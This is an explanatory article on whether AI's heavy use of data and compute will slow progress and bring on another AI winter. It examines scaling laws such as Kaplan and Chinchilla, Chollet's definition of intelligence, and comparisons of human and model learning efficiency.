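# Data and compute efficiency as a limit on AI progress, and the risk of another AI winter

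## What is the argument that AI learns too inefficiently?

Some researchers argue that AI progress will stall unless AI learns more efficiently. Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. Today's AI systems learn from far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, and developers have made much of their recent progress by adding still more data and computing power. Some researchers also fear that a stall would end the investment boom and bring on an "AI winter", a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after AI fails to meet expectations.

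The argument that AI learns too inefficiently predates ChatGPT. Axios' *More data, more problems* (2019) described researchers who, inspired by how children learn, hoped to train a system on a tiny fraction of the usual data and then apply it to a problem it had not been trained on. A year later, the technology journalist David Curry (2020) linked the rising cost of training to the risk of a winter in *Will Escalating Computational Costs Cause Another AI Winter?*. In November 2026, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), for which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, made part of the same argument. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits the chief advances of the past five years to scaling, which means building systems with ever more data and compute, and finds that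 scaling is now running into constraints on both.

### How a language model learns

The argument is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets those numbers. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates in the podcast's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that current frontier models have roughly five trillion parameters. A model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

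Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. The parameters start at random values, and developers run a large text collection through the network. At each point in the text, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how far off these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the text. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. The training algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, and shifts them all a little in the better direction. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text. Because good prediction depends on grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, the model also acquires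 a good deal of each.

Engineers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text therefore takes a hundred times the compute.

After pre-training, a model is good at continuing documents but not very good at doing what a user asks. Developers usually train it on worked examples from people, and then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass certain tests. A checker scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

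In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel describes RL as a way to generate training data. Developers use compute to find good attempts, then train the model to predict them, much as it earlier learned to predict web text. This only works if the model already has some chance of success. Patel says this is why developers also need enormous numbers of demonstrations from human experts, including specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files. He adds that a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO, an RL algorithm, has the model generate hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task.

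When training ends, the model's parameters normally stay fixed. Answering a user's question then uses inference compute, including for any step-by-step reasoning the model writes before its answer. A model can still learn a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning), but this doesn't change its parameters, so it can't carry what it learned into the next conversation without a separate store of notes. Complaints that AI learns inefficiently usually refer to training, and whether quick in-context learning makes up for that inefficiency is a separate question.

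### Trading data for compute

Greater sample efficiency can mean lower compute efficiency. Suppose two models of 100 million parameters reach the same loss, but the first trained once on five million tokens and the second trained ten times on one million tokens. By the rule of thumb above, the first run used 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the second used 6 × 10¹⁵. The second model was five times as sample-efficient but half as compute-efficient.

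Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried this trade deliberately in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which asked how best to train a model when data are fixed and compute is unlimited. Their recipe combined repeated passes over the data with larger models, regularization (techniques that discourage a network from memorizing its training text) and ensembles, in which several models pool their predictions. At 200 million tokens, a tiny amount by industry standards, they estimated that the best version of this recipe would match a baseline trained on 5.17 times as much data. They extrapolated this estimate to ever larger models, so it describes a limit approached as compute grows rather than the result of a single practical training run.

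A developer with plenty of text but few chips trains on each document about once. So the complaint that AI learns inefficiently is incomplete until someone says which resource is short. For example, a method that uses more compute to save data helps a company that has run out of text, but not one that has run out of electricity.

### What counts as a new problem

Critics often say that AI needs so much data because it cannot cope with new problems. A "new problem" could mean three different things. The easiest kind is a new instance of a practised task, such as multiplying two numbers that never appeared together in training. A harder kind is a new combination of known skills, such as writing a sonnet about tax law after training on many sonnets and a lot of tax law, but never on the two combined. The hardest kind is a task whose rules the solver has to discover, such as a video game without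 instructions, where the player must find out what the buttons do and what counts as winning. The ARC-AGI tests probe the ability to solve this third kind.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the first of those tests, proposes a similar scale. "Local generalization" is handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system has not seen. "Broad generalization" is handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. One of his examples is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. "Extreme generalization" is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. Chollet's scale grades systems by how flexible they are, while the three meanings above sort problems by what is new in them, so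 the two do not match exactly. A new combination of skills, for example, might require very little flexibility or a great deal.

He also distinguished between problems that are new to a system and problems that are new to its developers. Developers may anticipate a task that the system has never seen and build in the knowledge needed to solve it. The system's success is then partly due to their foresight, which can't be detected by checking only the system's training data.

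Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start (its "priors"), how much experience it had, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they weren't told about beforehand, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Much of the debate over efficiency draws on this definition.

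Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence under this definition, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like if they have unlimited training data or can build in unlimited knowledge. He uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A chess program's strength is not evidence of such an ability.

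Chollet offered this definition as something researchers could measure and work towards, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that efficient skill acquisition captures everything we intuitively mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of it. The definition is also broader than sample efficiency, because it corrects for prior knowledge as well as counting experience. A learner that needs few examples because its makers built in most of the answer would be sample-efficient, but not very intelligent by Chollet's definition.

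### The argument in five steps

The argument for a slowdown starts from the premise that each gain in performance takes far more data and compute than the last. IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* attributes this to the flexibility of neural networks. In an older style of model, an expert picks the variables that matter and the computer only has to find good values for them, which is quick but fails when the expert has left something out. A neural network lacks this guidance, so it needs vastly more computation to match the expert's model, though it can surpass that model with enough data and computation. Curry cited a 2018 OpenAI finding that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. Researchers have since fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that describe how a model's loss changes with the resources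 used to train it.

The second step of the argument compares models with people, who learn new tasks from far less data. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a frontier model. In *More learning, less data*, the machine-learning researcher Albert Gu concludes that because humans can learn from so little, there must be a learning algorithm, training objective or network design that is more sample-efficient than the current ones. This step claims both that the gap exists and that the learning method causes it. Someone could accept the gap but attribute it to something else, such as what evolution supplies before birth.

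None of this would slow progress if data and compute were unlimited, so the third step of the argument is that their supply cannot keep growing as it has. The worry is that developers are using up the stock of good human writing, and that chips, electricity and money will limit compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered it almost certain that compute could not keep growing at the previous decade's rate. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the AI100 panel finds that new high-quality data are running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how AI might move from human-level to superhuman ability, lists data as a possible bottleneck but suggests that a shortage might slow progress without stopping it, because developers could use compute to produce more data through simulations and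 the recorded activity of AI agents.

Step four of the argument is that efficiency is not improving fast enough to sustain progress if growth in data and compute slows. If the data and compute needed for a given result halved every year, even a flat supply would allow steady progress. CSET found hardware and algorithmic improvements promising but "unlikely to fully offset" a slowdown in the growth of computing. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years, and thinks developers have mostly widened and improved the data. His doubt does not extend to compute efficiency, which could have risen quickly over the same years. In 2020 Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, told Curry that one of the field's biggest challenges was to find methods "much more efficient in terms of the data and compute power required".

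The fifth step in the argument is that a slowdown would make funding collapse. Investors are paying now for abilities that they expect later. If those abilities come late, revenue disappoints and spending falls, and since progress has depended on spending, it slows further. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned in *Deep Learning* (2018) that inflated promises risked another winter like that of the 1970s, and that executives who were investing heavily might be disappointed. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) raised the same prospect after nearly a decade of hype. William Eden adds a commercial reason, recounted in an Effective Altruism Forum post called *the prospect of an ai winter*. He argues that most of the value in automation requires very high reliability, and that going from 99% to 99.9% or 99.99% is far harder than reaching 99% was. The AI100 panel reports fears of a financial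 bubble, and Constantin quotes its judgment that "AI is not yet paying its way."

A person can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives one reason to do so. A human trainee who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would be a hopeless investment, because a lifetime is too short and the trainee could then work on only one project at a time. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can still be profitable. On this view, AI companies could stay in business even if their models remained poor learners and improved slowly.

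*But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns of catastrophe from superhuman AI, gives another reason. It cites the talent and the hundreds of billions of dollars a year now going into the field, and the field's record of finding new designs when old ones ran into obstacles. It also says that people have wrongly forecast an imminent winter for a decade. The reply applies to an earlier part of the argument too, because step four would no longer hold if a new design learned more efficiently. CSET took a position in between. It expected researchers to turn from sheer computing power towards better methods and more specific applications, with progress continuing in a different form.

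The financial conclusion could also be true even if the technical premises are false. Investors could lose money because they paid too much for data centres, or because competition drove prices down, while models kept improving at the same pace.

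## How quickly do the returns to more data and compute shrink?

Researchers measure the returns by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, recording their final loss, and fitting a scaling law to the results. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which multiplying a resource by some factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. If doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%, cutting it by another 5% takes another doubling, and each doubling adds twice as many parameters as the one before.

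### The formulas and where they came from

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When nothing else limited the model, loss fell in proportion to 1/N^0.076 as the number of parameters N grew, to 1/D^0.095 as the number of training tokens D grew, and to 1/C^0.050 as compute C grew. Tenfold more compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%. The network's shape hardly affected the loss, as a network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrow layers.

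The same paper explains why training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. When a token passes through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models needed less data to reach a given loss. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built several models with between 175 and 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

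This advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, but Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length. Their measurements partway through a run therefore looked worse than the results of a run planned to stop at that point. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla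 did better on nearly every test.

They summarised their runs in a formula that most later work has used:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no amount of scaling would remove, because even a perfect model couldn't predict a writer's every word. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on finite text. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two terms together are the reducible loss.

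The published constants contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of points on a published chart, and the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The original constants also implied training a model of Chinchilla's scale on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 20, which is the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

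| Fit | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

### The price of halving the reducible loss

The compute-optimal split between parameters and data is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. At that split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, since otherwise the developer could lower the loss by moving compute from parameters to data or from data to parameters. The parameter term and the data term therefore stay in the same ratio as the budget grows, so halving the reducible loss requires halving both terms.

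With Hoffmann's constants, halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times the tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, so halving both terms takes about 91 times the compute. Hoffmann's table of compute-optimal runs is consistent with this. In that table, going from one billion to ten billion parameters takes about 152 times the compute, and the formula gives a 54% fall in reducible loss.

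The corrected constants reduce the compute needed for one halving to about 49 times the starting amount. That is still a large increase, and a second halving multiplies it by 49 again, to about 2,400 times the starting amount.

These multiples depend on how much of the loss counts as reducible, which is hard to measure. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, studied a formula that raises the sum of the parameter and data terms to a power k, so that the value of extra data depends on the size of the model. On one set of 302 runs, their fit lowered E, the estimated floor, from 0.45 to 0.03. They warn against taking 0.03 as the true floor, because no run was large enough for the loss to level off. On the same runs, Hoffmann's form of the equation implies that halving the reducible loss takes about 230 times the compute, and the new form implies about 15,000 times. The two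 forms give nearly the same losses, but halving the reducible loss is a much bigger drop when almost all of the loss counts as reducible.

### Small falls in loss and large gains in ability

Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of only 3%. The measured gap on a test set of ordinary web pages was similar, at 3.5%. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0%. On a hard reading-comprehension test, the scores were 82.3% and 71.6%, so Chinchilla made over a third fewer mistakes.

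One reason is that E makes up most of the loss and is the same for both models. The reducible part fell by about 19%.

Loss is also an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a certain piece of chemistry, and the probability a model gives to the right answer on those tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss falls by only about 0.002, but the model now usually succeeds at a kind of question it used to usually fail.

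Small improvements in accuracy can make a large difference on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. So each improvement in loss could require far more data and compute than the last while the length of the tasks a model can complete keeps growing at a steady or even rising rate.

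A model with a lower loss can also do worse on some tasks. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the test collection, but did worse on four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The benefit of a lower loss depends on the task, and scaling laws for loss can't predict it.

### Could much larger models learn from much less data?

Larger models need less data, but in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that size alone would not make them learn as efficiently as people. He says even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed for the same loss only about tenfold, while people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than AI. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), roughly twenty times the number of parameters he attributes to frontier models, but he concludes that people must be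 on a different scaling curve rather than further along the same one.

His arithmetic is about right. In a compute-optimal model, the parameter term is β/α times the data term, or 0.82 times with Hoffmann's constants. Infinitely many parameters would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without changing the loss. The developer could then divide the data by 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. The corrected constants give about 7.1. Neither result depends on A, B, E or the size of the original model. A model with twenty times the parameters could reach the same loss with about 4.5 times less data, but training it would take 4.4 times the compute.

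The result depends on starting from a compute-optimal model. Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal because small models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. For such a model, lack of parameters accounts for most of the reducible loss, and having infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 55 with Hoffmann's constants, or about 165 with the corrected ones. Both reductions are much more than tenfold but well short of the gap Patel describes.

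Patel's argument also assumes that the formula holds for enormous models trained on little text, far outside the range of Hoffmann's runs. There is some reason to doubt this. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter from their main fit because the losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The corrected formula fitted these runs badly. Videau and colleagues found that the usual formula erred most when model size and data were badly out of balance, and that their version did better there. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that a formula linking model size and data also fits better in several other sets of runs.

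But these doubts do little to strengthen the case for a larger model. The five excluded runs did unusually badly, and they would support very large models only if they had done unusually well. The formula in *Skaling* has the same condition for the best split, and its fitted exponents give a maximum data saving of between 2.6 and 8.6 times. For the published fits, Patel is right that other constants would not change the nature of the result.

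The more important assumption is that the training recipe stays fixed. Hoffmann's models were standard transformers that made less than one full pass over the data, and the formula describes models trained that way. A better recipe could make B smaller or β larger. With β at 0.28, shrinking B about sevenfold would give a model the same data term from a thousandth of the text, and shrinking it about 48-fold would do so from a millionth. Kim and colleagues' estimated fivefold saving came partly from changing the recipe. So Patel has a good argument against relying on larger versions of the same models, but we can't use it to estimate how much a new method could save.

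### Why the returns might follow a power law

How far a new method could change the exponents depends on where they come from, and researchers disagree about that.

One explanation for shrinking returns is that the skills left to learn are increasingly rare. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge is made up of separate skills, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the nth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/n^(1+a). After the model has learned n skills, its remaining loss comes from all the rarer ones, whose frequencies add up to roughly 1/n^a. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N, loss falls as 1/N^a. The model also needs to see each skill some minimum number of times, so learning n skills takes about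 n^(1+a) tokens, and loss falls with the number of training tokens, D, as 1/D^(a/(1+a)). Overall loss could then fall smoothly even if the model learns many individual skills suddenly.

If a is 0.34, this reasoning gives a data exponent of 0.25, lower than either fitted value. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds a similar weakness, in that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. If the theory is broadly right, a learner that needed half as many examples of each skill would improve only the constant. Changing the exponent would require training data with a different balance of common and rare skills, or a learner that could work out rare skills from common ones.

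A second explanation is that the exponent is smaller when the data have more dimensions, meaning more independent ways in which examples can vary. A network has to approximate a complicated function, which is a little like covering a curved surface with flat tiles. Halving the width of the tiles takes twice as many along a line, four times as many on a surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. On this view, a new architecture would change only the constant, unless it reduced the number of dimensions the network had to cover.

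Both explanations place the cause in the data. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) analyzes a simplified model in which power laws in the data produce power laws in the loss. In that model, the power law in the data extends only so far, and performance levels off where it ends. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from measurements of text alone, using how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. The predictions closely matched the results from models trained for the paper on two small text collections.

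Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that those predictions, which put the data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, fit only the early part of training. Later, they argue, the exponent is close to one third, which they attribute to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. As the model grows more confident, softmax makes the training signal fade in a way that hardly depends on what the text is about. They also derive an exponent of one third for model size, based on how networks store more concepts than they have room for and how their layers average out errors. Together these give an exponent of one sixth for compute, so halving the reducible loss would take 2^6 = 64 times the compute. If they are right, better data and most new architectures can improve the constants but not the exponents. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more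 testing and allow that quite different systems might have better exponents.

### Has anyone improved the exponent?

A better constant saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but a better exponent saves a larger proportion as models grow. If the compute exponent rose from about 0.15, the value implied by Hoffmann's constants, to 0.20, halving the reducible loss would take 32 times the compute instead of 91 times.

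Most known improvements affect the constant. For example, Muon, a newer algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters, makes training about 40% more compute-efficient across scales. But Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report an architectural change that improves the exponent. They started with a shallower network, then made it deeper by copying its middle layers when training was between 50% and 80% complete. The idea was that networks learn simple patterns first and make better use of depth later.

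With each design tuned separately, a standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute as the growing network to reach the same loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰ FLOP. A growing network with 7.4 billion parameters, trained on eight times the largest compute budget used to fit the trend, reached a slightly lower loss than predicted. A smaller change, which rescaled the signal between blocks of layers and added back the output of the early layers, also gave an advantage that increased with compute.

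This is good evidence that architecture can change the exponent, at least over the range they tested. The gain is modest, though. They project a 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly the budget of a modern pre-training run and about 8,000 times the compute of their largest experiment.

Better data helped less in the same study, where switching to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for educational value, improved scores on other tasks by a constant factor. However, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that how developers process data can change the exponent, so one comparison between two web collections doesn't rule out larger gains.

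Some of the clearest changes in exponent come from outside language. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on networks that predict the forces between atoms. When the designers built in the rule that rotating a molecule rotates the forces with it, the exponents for parameters, data and compute all changed. The network is more sample-efficient because it doesn't have to learn that rule from examples. But it is harder to think of an equally exact rule to build into a language model.

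## How much less data do people need than AI systems?

People are the best evidence that a learner could need far less data than today's models, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour and estimates a total of 200 million tokens by adulthood. At that rate, 16 waking hours a day for 18 years would come to 210 million words, or about 280 million tokens, so his total is rough. By his estimate, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had 50,000 times as much language as an adult, and one trained on 100 trillion has had 500,000 times as much. Patel describes the gap as close to a millionfold, which would take about 200 trillion tokens.

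He estimates that counting the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had 100 times as much data as a person. If it is 10 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has had 10,000 times as much. Counting the senses shrinks the gap by a factor of between 50 and 500.

Measured in bits, people receive more data than AI models do. An essay on the forum LessWrong estimates that each eye has about a million nerve fibres carrying about 10 bits a second each, and that the second eye adds only a fifth to the information from the first. Over 12 years of waking life, this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, receives 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, a 12-year-old has had 15 times as much data as the model.

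| What counts as data | Person | Model | Model's data as a multiple of the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, in tokens | 200 million | 10 to 100 trillion | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| All senses, in tokens | 10 to 100 billion | 10 to 100 trillion | 100 to 10,000 |
| Vision against text, in bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | about 0.07 |

The language figure is the most reliable of the three because it measures people and AI systems in the same unit. There is no agreed way to convert what a person sees into tokens, and most of what the eye sends is nearly identical from one second to the next. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who replied to the LessWrong essay, also pointed out that a comparison with sighted people should include the images used to train frontier models.

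### What children hear

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated upper and lower bounds for human language input. A 20-year-old who reads a lot might have had 400 million words, while one raised with little speech and few books might have had 30 million. After converting words to tokens, these bounds imply that the models above trained on about 19,000 to 2.5 million times as much language as a person receives. Frank's own range was lower, at 1,000 to 100,000 times, because he used GPT-3 and Chinchilla, which trained on much less text than current models do.

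More recent estimates fall within Frank's range of 6 to 60 million words by age five. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* treats 5 million words as up to a year of a child's input, or perhaps 25 million by age five. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put the figure at about 50 million by age five, when children process grammar much as adults do. Patel's figure for adults could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that matters little when people and AI systems differ by a factor of at least tens of thousands.

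### Driving and robot control

Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training, Patel estimates that the total is a thousand to ten thousand times less than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

This is plausible for Tesla but looks high for Waymo. The LessWrong essay gives about 200 million autonomous miles for Waymo and 10 billion for Tesla's customers. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, those are about 7 million and 330 million hours, or roughly 70 and 3,600 times the 93,000 or so hours in 16 years of waking life. Neither total is an exact measure of training data, since Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles and a company need not train on every mile its cars drive.

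The same essay attributes much of the difference to the car's computer, which can only hold a small model, and smaller models need more data to reach the same performance. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, while the brain has over 3,000 times as many synapses. Byrnes doubts that hardware is the main obstacle. He argues that no existing algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours, because somebody would already have used it to build a self-driving car. The essay's author replied that a much larger version of an existing game-playing agent, given about two years of varied driving, had perhaps a 60% chance of matching a human driver. Neither has experimental evidence that settles the disagreement.

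Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. But the human operator already knows how objects move and what the task is for, and only has to learn the controls. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people need little data to add a skill than that they need little data to learn to handle objects in the first place.

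### Evolution as a head start

One objection to all these comparisons is that evolution trained people for hundreds of millions of years before they were born. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but each of its three billion letters is one of four and takes only two bits, so the total is about 750 megabytes. Five trillion parameters at two bytes each would take 10 terabytes, over 13,000 times as much. Patel concludes that evolution probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions, while the equivalent of setting the parameters happens during a person's life.

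This is a good argument against inherited parameters, but a short rule can still save a learner a lot of data, as with the rotation rule that designers built into molecular networks. Frank describes two possible inherited advantages. Infants might be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or their brain structure might lead them to acquire it quickly. The LessWrong essay adds inborn drives such as curiosity, which could steer a child towards useful experience.

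An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), described in the LessWrong essay, shows how much prior knowledge can help. They altered a simple platform game so that people could no longer recognise its objects. When they hid the main visual cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under two, and many resorted to memorising moves. A curiosity-driven learning agent did about as well on a related game after similar changes as before, because it had never relied on those cues. The experiment can't show whether the players were born with this knowledge or learned it as children.

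If evolution gave people the advantage, AI developers would still have to reproduce it. The genome's small size is mildly encouraging, because whatever evolution produced must be compact.

### Other senses and rehearsal

People can see and touch what words refer to, but the sheer quantity of this sensory data does not seem to explain why they need fewer words than AI systems. Patel and Byrnes both note that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes recalled, without rechecking the figure, that vision makes up over 99% of the data reaching the brain. If so, the bit count above implies that a blind child receives about a seventh as much information as the text collection contains, while a sighted child receives 15 times as much. The essay's author gives the other senses a much larger share, so the estimate for a blind child is uncertain. But if the quantity of sensory data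 explained human learning, losing most of it should impair learning far more than it does.

Blind children still move, handle things and get responses from other people, so what they learn this way could matter even if the number of bits does not. Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI* describes a theory in which children create their own chances to learn by pointing, crawling and vocalising. A model does not choose its pre-training data.

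People also rehearse, so they might learn from each sentence many times. The brain replays past experiences, and *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* argues that models of child development leave out the language that learners generate for themselves. But to turn 200 million tokens into 10 trillion this way over 18 years, the brain would have to process about 17,600 tokens a second, day and night, which is far faster than speech. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that unconscious simulation might run that fast, but Byrnes found this implausible.

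Byrnes also argues that someone replaying a memory is usually not paying attention to anything new, so rehearsal takes the place of fresh data. He thinks imagined practice should still be counted for machines. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, played 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, he says, the 40 million would still matter for understanding how it learns. A company short of real data can ignore imagined games, but they have to be counted when comparing how brains and programs learn.

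### Fairer comparisons

Comparing a model's whole training with a person's whole life also ignores how little data each needs to learn something new once it has background knowledge. The LessWrong essay points out that a trained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. A child who already knows about animals can learn the word "zebra" from one example. On tasks like these, in-context learning brings models much closer to people in data efficiency, at least within one conversation.

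Models also learn far more than any one person, including dozens of languages, many branches of science and law, and large amounts of code. This breadth could account for a large part of the gap in data. But a thousand people who each took in 200 million tokens, with no overlap, would have had 200 billion tokens between them, and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would still have had 50 times as much. Breadth would account for the whole gap only if the model had the knowledge of 50,000 such people.

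People and language models also have different learning goals. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the exact next token, and language models have been better than people at this since at least 2022, according to the LessWrong essay. People learn to speak and reason without getting that good at prediction. We therefore can't use a scaling law to estimate how much less data people need by calculating how much text a model needs to reach a "human" loss.

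### Why the next skill still takes so much data

None of these objections fully answers one of Patel's arguments. Even if pre-training only makes up for evolution and childhood, it should leave the model as well prepared as an educated adult, who doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. Yet for each skill they want to add, developers hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up scoring guides. Patel compares this to spending a couple of decades on courses and millions of practice tasks to learn how to polish a Word file.

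However, this evidence comes from what developers buy, which may be much more than a model needs to learn the basics. If a model will serve millions of users, paying another expert to remove a rare mistake can be worthwhile. A person who has just learned a programming language also makes plenty of mistakes. To measure the gap, researchers would have to give people and trained models the same few examples of a new skill and hold both to the same standard of reliability.

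Models may also need more data than people because they practise inefficiently. The LessWrong essay emphasises that current RL for language models learns from actual scored attempts, while a person can imagine what would happen and discard a bad plan without trying it. An AI agent can do something similar with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of its actions.

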